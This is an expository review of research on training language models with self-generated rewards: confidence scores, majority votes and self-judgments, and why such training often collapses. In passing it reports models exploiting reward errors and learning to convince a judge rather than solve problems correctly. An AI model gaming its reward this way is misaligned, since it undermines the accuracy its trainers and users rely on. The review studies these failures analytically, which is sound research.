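In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 competitive programming problems. The model is a small Qwen model that learned from the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They left out majority voting because correct programs can look quite different, so it is hard to tell whether two programs agree without running them. They used four confidence rewards, including **probability disparity**, the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. For comparison, they also trained the model with GRPO and rewards from real test cases.

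At step 10, answers were about 7,300 tokens long. By step 100, they had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens with the confidence rewards, compared with about 5,300 with test cases. The density of words associated with reasoning fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 with the confidence rewards, but was still 11.4 with test cases. The repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030.

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose before it fell. These figures are for runs with 16 rollouts per problem:

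| Reward | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) | about 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) | about 8,000 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) | about 8,180 |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) | under 650 |

Training on test cases had reached 15.4% by step 100, so the low-entropy reward was briefly ahead. With 16 rollouts, three of the rewards surprisingly ended with answers close to the 8,192-token limit, although the same three ended with short answers with 8 or 12 rollouts. It is unclear whether answers in the 16-rollout runs shrank first and lengthened later, or whether separate runs went in different directions. An averaged reward allows either outcome, since a short confident answer and a long predictable one can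 both score well.

The confidence rewards also reduced the share of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. With probability disparity as the reward, pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105.

Some of this damage was hard to undo. Jin and colleagues took models from different points in the self-certainty run and trained them for 40 more steps with test cases. The model from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as training on test cases from the beginning, but the model from step 105 reached only 12.0%. Models trained with the low-entropy reward recovered better, reaching 14.8% even from step 105.

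Jin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a longer training limit and added random rewards as a control. The model trained on random rewards scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best model trained on a confidence reward. It also beat all four confidence-trained models on AIME 2024. In this setup, there is no sign that rewarding confidence taught the model anything useful by the end of training.

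### Better formatting, fewer transition words

To study how answers change as accuracy rises and then falls, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several small Qwen models on the 7,500 MATH training problems with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Accuracy generally improved until about step 20, then declined, eventually below its starting level. In some runs, answers suddenly became much shorter as the updates grew extremely large.

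For Qwen2.5-3B, they counted correct answers on MATH-500 separately from correctly formatted ones:

| Step | Correct and correctly formatted | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

A test that requires the right format would show a gain of 28 problems by step 20. But the model was already solving those problems, or at least just as many, before training. It had simply failed to present 31 of its correct answers properly. By step 40, formatting was no longer a problem, but the model was solving 30 fewer problems than at the start. (The paper's text puts the final total at 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261. The number 235 is the total of wrong answers.)

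Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of transition words such as "but", "wait" and "because". Models tend to be uncertain where these words appear, so rewarding low entropy discourages their use. Using fewer of them can help a rambling model reach an answer within the length limit, but a model that loses too many may commit to its first idea without checking it.

The frequencies are only loosely consistent with this. Under self-certainty, the frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 steps and then hardly changed. Much of the drop therefore happened while accuracy was still improving. Showing that the missing words cause the decline would require an intervention, such as making a trained model use them again and checking whether its accuracy recovers.

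### Confidence in wrong answers

With majority voting, the simplest measure of confidence is how many rollouts agree. He et al. checked whether that agreement could be trusted by tracking reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, the vote gives each a reward of 1 and the answer key would give each 0, so reward accuracy is zero.

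For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by about step 200. This can only happen if the rollouts agree almost completely and are almost always wrong. Anyone who used agreement to decide which answers to trust would then trust nearly all the wrong ones.

At step 105, Jin and colleagues sampled eight programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and compared the confidence scores of correct and incorrect programs. Models trained on confidence rewards gave higher scores to both groups, and the two groups' scores overlapped more than they did for the model trained on test cases. Their confidence was therefore a less reliable sign of whether a program would work.

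This comparison shows how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. It does not measure calibration directly, because self-certainty and entropy aren't probabilities of being correct. Answer length may also explain part of the result, because the confidence rewards had made the answers much shorter. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as overconfident later in training. Their evidence is less direct, because they rely on falling entropy, fewer transition words and lower accuracy.

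### Which models last longer

He et al. compared base models with fine-tuned versions, using majority voting on DAPO. In the Qwen family, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while the fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. The Llama models failed sooner. The base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while the fine-tuned Tulu-3-8B-SFT improved at first and collapsed later.

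The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B failed at about the same time as the base model, so fine-tuning did not always help. The type of fine-tuning matters, and the Qwen model that lasted had been trained on 800,000 samples of good reasoning. The comparison between the Qwen and Llama families is also imperfect because the Llama models were about five times larger and were fine-tuned differently.

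The Qwen model that stayed stable here collapsed when Jin and colleagues trained it on programming problems, with its answers shrinking to around a thousand tokens within 100 steps. Whether a model collapses can therefore depend on the combination of reward and task.

Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning, because their base models improved and their instruction-tuned models gained little. They also averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved clearly, but at 20% the improvement was small or absent. The mixtures that improved had higher entropy before training, so Zhang and colleagues argue that initial entropy determines whether these rewards help.

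He and colleagues disagree, because their base models had higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. The two results are compatible if one concerns early gains and the other concerns how long a model can train before it collapses. A base model that often formats its answers badly has more to gain in the first 20 steps, but a larger early gain is weak evidence that it can train for longer.

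### Predicting how well a model will learn

He et al. propose testing a model by how long it trains before collapsing. Their **Model Collapse Step** is the first training step at which reward accuracy under majority voting falls below 1%. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, models that collapsed later also tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained with the correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as the gap between a model's pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

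The test also takes less computation than a full training run. The seven models took 662 steps in total, with settings chosen to make them collapse quickly. He and colleagues estimate that this requires about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training every model on the real answers.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the seven collapse steps fall into two groups, with three models lasting 14 to 22 steps and four lasting 112 to 195. The correlation may therefore depend mostly on the difference between the groups and be less useful for choosing between two similar models. Second, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and at least one Qwen model can partly reproduce them from memory.

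The method needs correct answers, although He and colleagues say it does not. Their definition uses reward accuracy, which compares the vote with an answer key. One could instead watch for the point at which nearly all rollouts agree, but a model that had learned to answer every question correctly would also reach that point.

### Larger models and other tasks

Most of these runs used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The largest was Qwen3-14B-Base, which Shafayat and colleagues trained with majority voting on the same three sets of problems. It stayed stable on MATH, gave mixed results on past AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO, much like the 7-billion-parameter model.

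Model size has no consistent effect within this range. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and that an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model collapsed about 40 steps before a 3-billion-parameter one. They suggest larger models may be quicker to exploit errors in the reward.

The clearest exception to the general pattern is a code experiment in which Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with self-certainty. It scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% after training on test cases, and kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On the newer problems in v6, the two methods were almost tied, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can benefit from confidence rewards without severe collapse. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder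 collapsed much like the smallest model. The run may also have been too short to show a later decline.

In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* described when training without labels works as still an open question. The long runs in this section show that collapse is a serious risk for small models on mathematics and short programs, but none used a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones, or long tasks such as changing a large codebase.

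## Why training on one problem strengthens the model's first preference

Majority voting rewards the model's most common current answer, and each update increases that answer's lead over the others. For a single problem, one can calculate how fast the lead grows, and the rate is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Several theorems about self-reward describe this process. Some describe the outcome as improvement and others as collapse, mostly because they use different definitions of success.

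### How one update changes the odds

Suppose training uses only one prompt, and the optimiser can set the probability of each answer freely. With a KL penalty of weight β, it maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a fixed reward r, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Substitution confirms this. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

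Since a majority vote rewards only the leading answer, the update multiplies that answer's probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling and leaves the others alone. If that probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the correct answer has 0.30, other answers share the remaining 0.30, and β is 1. The wrong answer's odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by e (2.72) gives odds of 1.81, or a probability of 0.64. He et al. apply this formula repeatedly, each time using the current policy as the new reference. The table compares this with keeping the reference model fixed.

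| Full updates | Wrong answer, reference reset | Correct answer, reference reset | Wrong answer, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

The update scales down every losing answer by the same factor, even a close second, so the correct answer always keeps half of the remaining probability. If the correct answer had started at 0.40, the same figures would show the model learning rapidly.

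### What a fixed reference can hold back

If the reference is fixed, the second update has the same reward and starting point as the first, so it has the same optimum. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, proves this for unnormalised majority-vote rewards.

That condition matters because GRPO does normalise. When 40% of rollouts earn the reward, the standard deviation is 0.49, so the gap between a rewarded and an unrewarded rollout becomes 2.04 instead of 1. The gap widens as agreement grows. Repeating the calculation with these gaps and a fixed reference raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.84, then 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99, without halting. This doesn't predict what any real run will do, because real groups are finite and the reward has no further effect once all the rollouts agree. But it does show that a fixed reference doesn't guarantee a halt.

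The weight matters even more. A β of 1 makes the arithmetic easy, but it is far larger than the values people use:

| β | Factor by which one full update multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.04 (*DeepSeekMath*) | about 7 × 10^10 |
| 0.005 (He and colleagues' test of the penalty) | about 10^87 |
| 0.001 (a common setting) | about 10^434 |

With β at 0.001, the correct answer's probability falls below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ even if the reference is fixed. Keeping the wrong answer's probability below 0.90 with unnormalised rewards would require a β of at least 0.38, almost ten times the *DeepSeekMath* value. A penalty that strong would limit how much training could raise the probability of correct answers just as much.

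In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps keep a run from reaching this optimum at once. A small penalty can slow its progress slightly, which fits the roughly 40-step delay that He and colleagues measured.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 in He et al. shows what happens over many updates if the majority answer never changes and every step raises its probability. That probability approaches 1, and the remainder shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. In the limit, different solutions that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model always gives the same answer but can still explain it in different ways. This outcome is milder than the policy collapse seen in long runs.

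The assumptions in the main text are too weak to prove the conclusion. For example, a probability could rise at every step, from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, without ever passing 0.60. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum.

The stated rate doesn't hold for ordinary training either. Let η be the fraction of the distance that a step covers. Once the remainder is small, the appendix shows that each step multiplies it by about

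1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

This factor equals e^(−1/β) only if η is 1, that is, if every step reaches the optimum. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.94 instead of 0.37, and the wrong answer in the example takes nearly 40 steps instead of three to reach 0.93. With β = 0.001, the theorem's rate implies that one step is enough, but each step with η = 0.1 would still remove only about a tenth of the remainder.

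Even full updates approach the stated rate only gradually. In the example, the successive factors are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. The appendix presents the limiting factor as an upper bound for every step, but it is actually a lower bound, because early progress is slower. The appendix's assumptions still imply geometric convergence, but at a slower rate than stated.

He and colleagues also measured the process on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed. Its share started at 7–15% of the rollouts, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached 98.5–99.8% by step 50. Between steps 20 and 50, the combined share of all other answers shrank by an average of 8–12% per step. This supports a roughly geometric approach to certainty, but it doesn't test the formula's dependence on β, because their default settings have no KL penalty.

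In another test, the researchers generated one batch of eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates using the same rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. A theory of a single problem in isolation cannot explain this fall in accuracy.

### Other confidence rewards

The paper's abstract extends the conclusion to all intrinsic rewards, but the theorem covers only majority voting. For most other rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof that relies on the claim that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. That is true when the reward is the probability of the whole response, but it can fail when the reward is an average over tokens.

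Suppose one response has 10 tokens with probability 0.7 each, and another has 100 tokens with probability 0.96 each. The short response is more probable overall, at 0.028 compared with 0.017, but the long one has the higher average log-probability. He et al. acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because even a very unlikely response can score highly on it.

### When a majority vote is reliable

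A vote can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, or because a small sample happened to favour one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates these errors for questions with two possible answers. Let q be the chance that one rollout is correct and m the number of rollouts, which is odd. The chance that the vote differs from the model's true majority is at most

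e^(−2m(q − ½)²)

Extra rollouts make the vote more reliably correct if q is above one half and more reliably wrong if q is below it. The paper's bound on the trained model's error also includes the share of prompts for which the true majority answer is wrong, and adding rollouts or prompts does not reduce that share.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs only to be the most common. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, show that if it leads every other answer by at least Δ, the vote is wrong with probability at most

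(K − 1) × e^(−GΔ²/2)

for K possible answers and G rollouts. With three answers and a lead of 0.10, this limits the error to about 1.3% for 1,000 rollouts. For 64 rollouts the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no assurance. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ², so halving the lead requires about four times as many.

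The bound is cautious, but small groups are unreliable when the top two answers have similar probabilities. In the example with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the second-placed answer beats the first in about 37% of votes with eight rollouts and 17% with 64, counting each tie as half a win. The second-placed answer is the correct one here, so a small group sometimes rewards it by luck, while a group of a thousand rollouts would almost always reward the wrong answer.

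To identify a wrong majority, however strong its lead, one generally needs information from outside the model.

### When the runner-up wins

The same sampling noise weakens He and colleagues' first assumption. They confirmed that the majority answer was stable with 1,024 rollouts, but their usual runs use eight. Early votes for the second most common answer can make it the most common, and later votes then reinforce that change.

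*PowerFlow* (2026) proves that the policy converges on the answer that was most likely at the start, but it replaces sampled votes with their average result. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate what happens with sampled votes. If two answers start almost level and the steps are small, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

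initial gap / (σ × √step size)

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In the simulated example, with eight samples per step, the runner-up won 30% of runs. By this formula, cutting the step size to a quarter would reduce that to about 15%. As the step size approaches zero, so does the runner-up's chance of overcoming any fixed lead, which agrees with *PowerFlow*. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes σ but not the form of the formula.

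A leading answer can lose because of the network's shared weights as well as noise. Lowering the probability of a losing answer can also lower that of a leader that depends on the same weights. Hwang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on multiple-choice questions. Their predictions, made before training, identified the winning answers better than a logistic model fitted to the actual outcomes. A formula that ignored the shared weights fitted only if they assumed steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones.

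Once an answer had reached a probability of 95%, it remained the most likely answer on all 1,792 questions where training continued. These experiments used answers one token long, with no written reasoning, so the timing may differ for long solutions.

### Sharpening as a way to improve

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) treats the same concentration of probability as a possible benefit. A model may give its best response too rarely for ordinary sampling to find it reliably. Training can make that response common without adding any information, so fewer samples are needed later.

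The theorems use a fixed reward, the log-probability of a response under the starting model. The optimal model raises each starting probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, where β is the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 1, a 4-to-3 lead becomes 16 to 9. A smaller β widens the lead further.

They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the starting model's most likely response, on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The main difficulty is coverage, which they measure with

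C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the most likely response)

If that response has probability 0.40, its contribution to C is 2.5. If it has 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, the contribution is about 38,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Imitating the most probable of many samples comes close to this limit. Their version of DPO also needs the top response to be clearly more probable than any other, because two responses with nearly equal probabilities get almost the same reward.

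These theorems guarantee that training finds the most likely response, but that response may be incorrect and may not even contain the model's most likely answer. For example, a model could reach the correct answer through 40 different solutions with a probability of 1% each, and a wrong answer through one solution with a probability of 3%. Selecting the response with the highest log-probability would then give the wrong answer, even though a majority vote would favour the correct one.

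Whether likely responses are good is therefore an empirical question. Huang and colleagues had models generate 50 responses per prompt and trained them to imitate the most likely one. In relative terms, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K compared with greedy decoding of the original model. These gains are for the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happens if training continues. When the researchers selected the most likely of several samples without training, drawing more samples sometimes reduced accuracy. This happened when the model was weak at the task or when selection favoured answers too short to include the necessary reasoning.

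### Confidence counted as success

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* also uses log-probability as the reward, but recalculates it and resets the reference in every round. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the first is wrong. With β = 1, each full update squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so over four updates the wrong response's probability rises to 0.47, 0.61, 0.83 and then 0.98.

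The paper counts this as success. Its main theorem limits the failure rate, which is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. This rate doesn't depend on whether responses are correct, so a model that gave one fixed, wrong response to every prompt would have a failure rate of zero.

He and colleagues would describe the same outcome as amplifying an error. Both theorems describe a model becoming more certain, so they don't contradict each other. Their practical meaning depends on whether the starting model's preferred answers are usually correct, which neither theorem establishes.

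The theorem is also presented as showing that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its bound on the failure rate is

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of samples per round, T is the number of rounds, and κ₀ is the same coverage measure as C. Across all prompts and rounds, c is the lowest probability of a top response, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top response and the next one.

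The second term in the brackets, which contains κ₀, shrinks exponentially with more rounds. But c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. More rounds can therefore reduce this bound by at most half. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the influence of a poor start contains log(cκ₀), which is never positive, so by that formula no rounds are needed. A very uncertain starting model makes c small, so the first term stays large however long training continues.

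The theorem also assumes a minimum confidence and lead in every later round, rather than deriving them from the starting model. It therefore applies better to models that remain fairly confident than to how weak ones recover.

### Which results apply to written judgments

The theory of Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, does include correctness, and it covers written judgments directly. They define the **generation–verification gap** as

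accuracy after reweighting answers by the model's own judgments − accuracy before

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28) = 46% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap between accuracy among accepted answers and overall accuracy is 16 points. If the model accepts 40% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, accuracy among accepted answers is 22% and the gap is −8 points. The gap is positive whenever, on every prompt, better answers tend to receive more weight. Training then improves the model if the trained model matches the reweighted distribution closely enough.

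Song and colleagues measured this gap in base models, sampling 128 answers per prompt and prompting the models to judge them in several ways. On mathematics, small models such as Qwen2-0.5B had a gap of zero or less with nearly all of the judging prompts, even though they solved some problems. When the judge reasoned before giving a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute. The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds of self-improvement, and the answers became less diverse. The usable information in a model's judgments can therefore run out quickly. Measuring the gap requires known answers, so a model cannot use it to check itself.

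The odds calculation also applies to grades. If one answer's grade is d points higher than another's, a full update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(d/β). Suppose the first answer has probability 0.40 and a grade of 3, while the second has probability 0.30 and a grade of 4. With β = 1, the second becomes about twice as likely as the first after one update. A written judgment can therefore overturn the policy's first preference, which a reliable majority vote cannot do. If the grades never change and the reference keeps resetting, the policy converges on the highest-graded answer. DPO follows this only loosely because it ignores how far apart the grades are.

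Most of the other results don't extend this far. He et al. leave general-purpose self-rewarding methods, such as Yuan et al.'s, outside their analysis. They study a model prompted to check its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, but they class this as an external reward, and their theorem doesn't cover it. Huang et al. note that a judge's score fits their general definition of self-reward, but their training guarantees use log-probability, and they leave judging to future work. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites Yuan et al.'s experiment as consistent with its theory, but that experiment used written grades and measured win rates, and its theorem includes neither.

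None of these theorems covers many rounds of training in which the judge changes along with the policy. The bias towards probable text that Wataoka and colleagues found would push training towards sharpening. But if the judge can recognise good answers that the policy rarely gives, the policy could improve for as long as that ability lasts.

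## Why many problems trained together can end with one answer

The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained with majority voting on 17,000 problems ended up answering 1 to every problem. If majority voting only strengthened the model's first preference on each problem, training should have produced thousands of different answers, all given with great confidence. Updates for one problem must therefore change the answers to others, and how much harm they do seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on.

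### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of the DAPO dataset. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so runs on small subsets repeated each problem far more often.

| Problems in the subset | Average times the model saw each one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward inflation |
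| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward inflation |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward inflation |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward inflation |

The three smallest training set sizes were each run with three random seeds. The runs on 32 problems never collapsed, and the runs on 512 always did. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely and accuracy on those problems stayed high. Complete agreement leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, so longer training would probably have changed little. It is less clear that the runs on 128 problems would have stayed stable with longer training.

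The model was trained on most of the problems in the bottom row only once or twice, which is hardly enough to ruin its answers by reinforcing the same mistake on the same problem. Most of the damage must have come from updates made for other problems.

Keeping the number of steps fixed was important. In a separate comparison, the same researchers made one pass through each of four datasets, and the two largest showed clear reward inflation. But at 64 problems per step, the largest took about 875 steps and the smallest about 125, so longer training could explain the difference.

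He and colleagues propose local overfitting as the explanation. With few problems, the model can learn an answer to each through small changes that don't affect its general behaviour, while a large set requires changes throughout the network. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512.

This is fairly weak evidence. A factor of two is a modest difference between a stable model and a collapsed one, and they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, not on a common set of other questions. Their experiments with single problems also showed that training on one problem can correct the answer to another, so even very small training sets can affect answers to problems outside them.

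The number of problems can't be the whole explanation either. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, every majority-vote run used 1,024 problems. Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on science questions after 500 steps, but the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both mathematics and science.

### Test-time training on 40 problems

Test-time training, in which a model learns from the test questions as in TTRL, often uses small sets of problems, so He and colleagues tested whether the small size makes it safe. They trained the same model separately on 40 AMC 2023 problems and on the full DAPO set, using 40 problems per step in both cases. On the AMC problems, reward and accuracy rose and then levelled off, and the model also improved on AIME 2024. On DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell as before.

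They conclude that test-time training is a safe application, but this depends on what "safe" means. In their earlier experiment on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, scores on other tests rose, but the majority answers to all 32 problems were still wrong at the end. In test-time training, the answers to the training problems are the ones that matter. Training on a small set may limit the harm to other questions, but it doesn't correct the majority votes on the questions in the set.

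With other rewards, a smaller set may not help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on a judge's grades and found that using a random 20% of the data made the reward rise faster in training but lowered accuracy on held-out problems. The paper concludes that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning correct mathematics. If so, a model may need only a few problems to learn a trick that works on many.

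### One parameter shared by every problem

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes a mechanism for the effect of dataset size. Ding's model is simple enough to solve by hand. Each of N problems has two possible answers, arbitrarily labeled yes and no.

 The model's preference on problem i is a logit, the logarithm of the odds of answering yes:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to that problem, v is common to all the problems, and λ is how strongly the problems are coupled. In a language model, v could stand for anything that moves many answers in the same direction, such as a preferred number or a bias towards short answers.

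Suppose the model samples three answers per problem and rewards those in the majority. If p is the probability of yes, a yes earns a reward unless both other samples are no, which has probability (1 − p)². A no earns a reward unless both others are yes, which has probability p². The difference in their chances of reward is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, and the average push on the logit is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

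The push is positive when yes is ahead and negative when no is ahead, so a problem trained alone moves towards whichever answer is ahead. The push is 0.048 at p = 0.6 and 0.084 at p = 0.7, peaks at 0.096 near p = 0.79, and falls to 0.072 at p = 0.9.

How a group of problems behaves depends on where F rises and falls. Suppose half the problems have a 60% chance of yes and the other half a 40% chance, so their pushes on v cancel. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, the first half moves to 62.4% and pushes harder towards yes (0.058), while the second half moves to 42.4% and pushes less hard towards no (−0.037). The average push is now about +0.011, which moves v further towards yes.

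If the two halves start at 90% and 10% instead, the same shift produces an average push of about −0.004, which reverses the shift. Undecided problems, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79, amplify a common push, while more decided ones resist it.

### The critical number of problems

Amplification stops once the problems have made up their minds, so the outcome depends on which happens first. If η is the learning rate, the average change in one problem's logit per step is

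(η/N) × F for that problem + ηλ² × average F over all problems

As N grows, the first term shrinks because each problem appears in a smaller share of the batches, but the second term does not, because every problem contributes to v. With a larger training set, the model therefore takes longer to settle on an answer to each problem, and a push shared across problems has more time to grow.

Dividing the growth rate of a small common push by the speed at which the problems become decided, and adding up until they leave the unstable range, gives the logarithm of its total growth:

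Λ = λ² × N × ln(0.0962 / F at the start)

In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when Λ passed about 2.6, which corresponds to roughly thirteenfold growth. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c = 2.6 / [λ² × ln(0.0962 / F at the start)]

With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 60%, the logarithm is 0.695 and N_c is about 370. At 70%, the logarithm is 0.136 and N_c is about 1,900. The table lists other cases with the same threshold of 2.6.

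| Starting probability of the preferred answer | Critical number, λ = 0.1 | Critical number, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 190 | 50 |
| 60% | 370 | 90 |
| 70% | 1,900 | 480 |
| 75% | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 79% or more | No collapse | No collapse |

The figure of 370 falls between the 128 and 512 problems used in the language-model experiment, but only because of the choice of λ, which nobody has measured for that model. The simulated threshold was also about nine times higher with Adam, which developers commonly use for language models, than with plain gradient descent at the same coupling.

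### Tests in simulation

The simulations started with equal numbers of problems favouring each answer, and the majority answer was correct on 80% of the problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the self-reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Near the threshold, some runs ended with one answer for every problem and others with identical settings did not, depending on sampling noise early in training.

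Reducing λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical number from 60 to 5,750, which is close to the predicted inverse-square relationship. Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed, even though Ding trained most of them ten times longer.

When Ding raised the number of votes from 3 to 16 with GRPO, the critical number increased from 548 to 1,557. He and colleagues found that more rollouts brought collapse sooner, but both results can be true because Ding adjusted the learning rate to keep training speed similar across group sizes.

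These simulations confirm that the approximate formula describes the simplified model. Whether it describes a neural network is a separate question.

### Tests in a small Transformer

Ding trained a two-layer Transformer to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, training continued on majority votes alone. In one version, the number of runs that collapsed rose from none of six with 16 problems to all six with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model less confident, also made collapse more common.

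A second version ran the network on the digits in both orders and subtracted one output from the other. This cancels anything that shifts both outputs equally, including the shared push towards one answer. None of its 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs did when Ding added a strong shared parameter back.

The first of these results follows partly from the network's design. Swapping the two halves of the digits must reverse this network's answer, so it cannot answer yes to every possible input. It could still memorise yes for each training problem, but it couldn't learn yes as a general rule. The added parameter makes that rule possible again, and the near-universal collapse that followed is good evidence that training will lead to it.

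Predicting individual outcomes worked less well. Before training on votes, Ding used the network's gradients to measure how much an update on one problem would change the answers to others, then put these measurements into the simulation. Its forecasts matched the usual outcome in 71% of 154 combinations of settings and dataset size, while always predicting collapse would have matched 73%. On average, the simulation gave collapse a 46% probability, but 71% of runs collapsed.

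The forecasts ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well, mainly by separating the networks with no shared push from the rest. Nearly all the errors were missed collapses, most of them in the second version with only a weak shared parameter added. The forecasts also missed 17 collapses among the 42 runs of a confident network in the first version, which the theory placed almost entirely outside the unstable range.

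Part of the problem is that the coupling changes as the network learns. Coupling is protective when becoming surer of one answer also makes the network surer of its existing answers to other problems. In one case, this protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. But the coupling changed much less in the confident network, so its collapses remain unexplained.

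### Rewarding a balanced batch

If training pushes the model towards one answer, one possible remedy is to reward variety across the batch. Ding added a bonus of β × H, where H is the entropy of the answer distribution averaged over all the problems in a batch. The bonus is largest when yes and no are equally common across the batch. It lets the model become certain about each problem as long as the answers balance, unlike a bonus for rare answers to a single problem.

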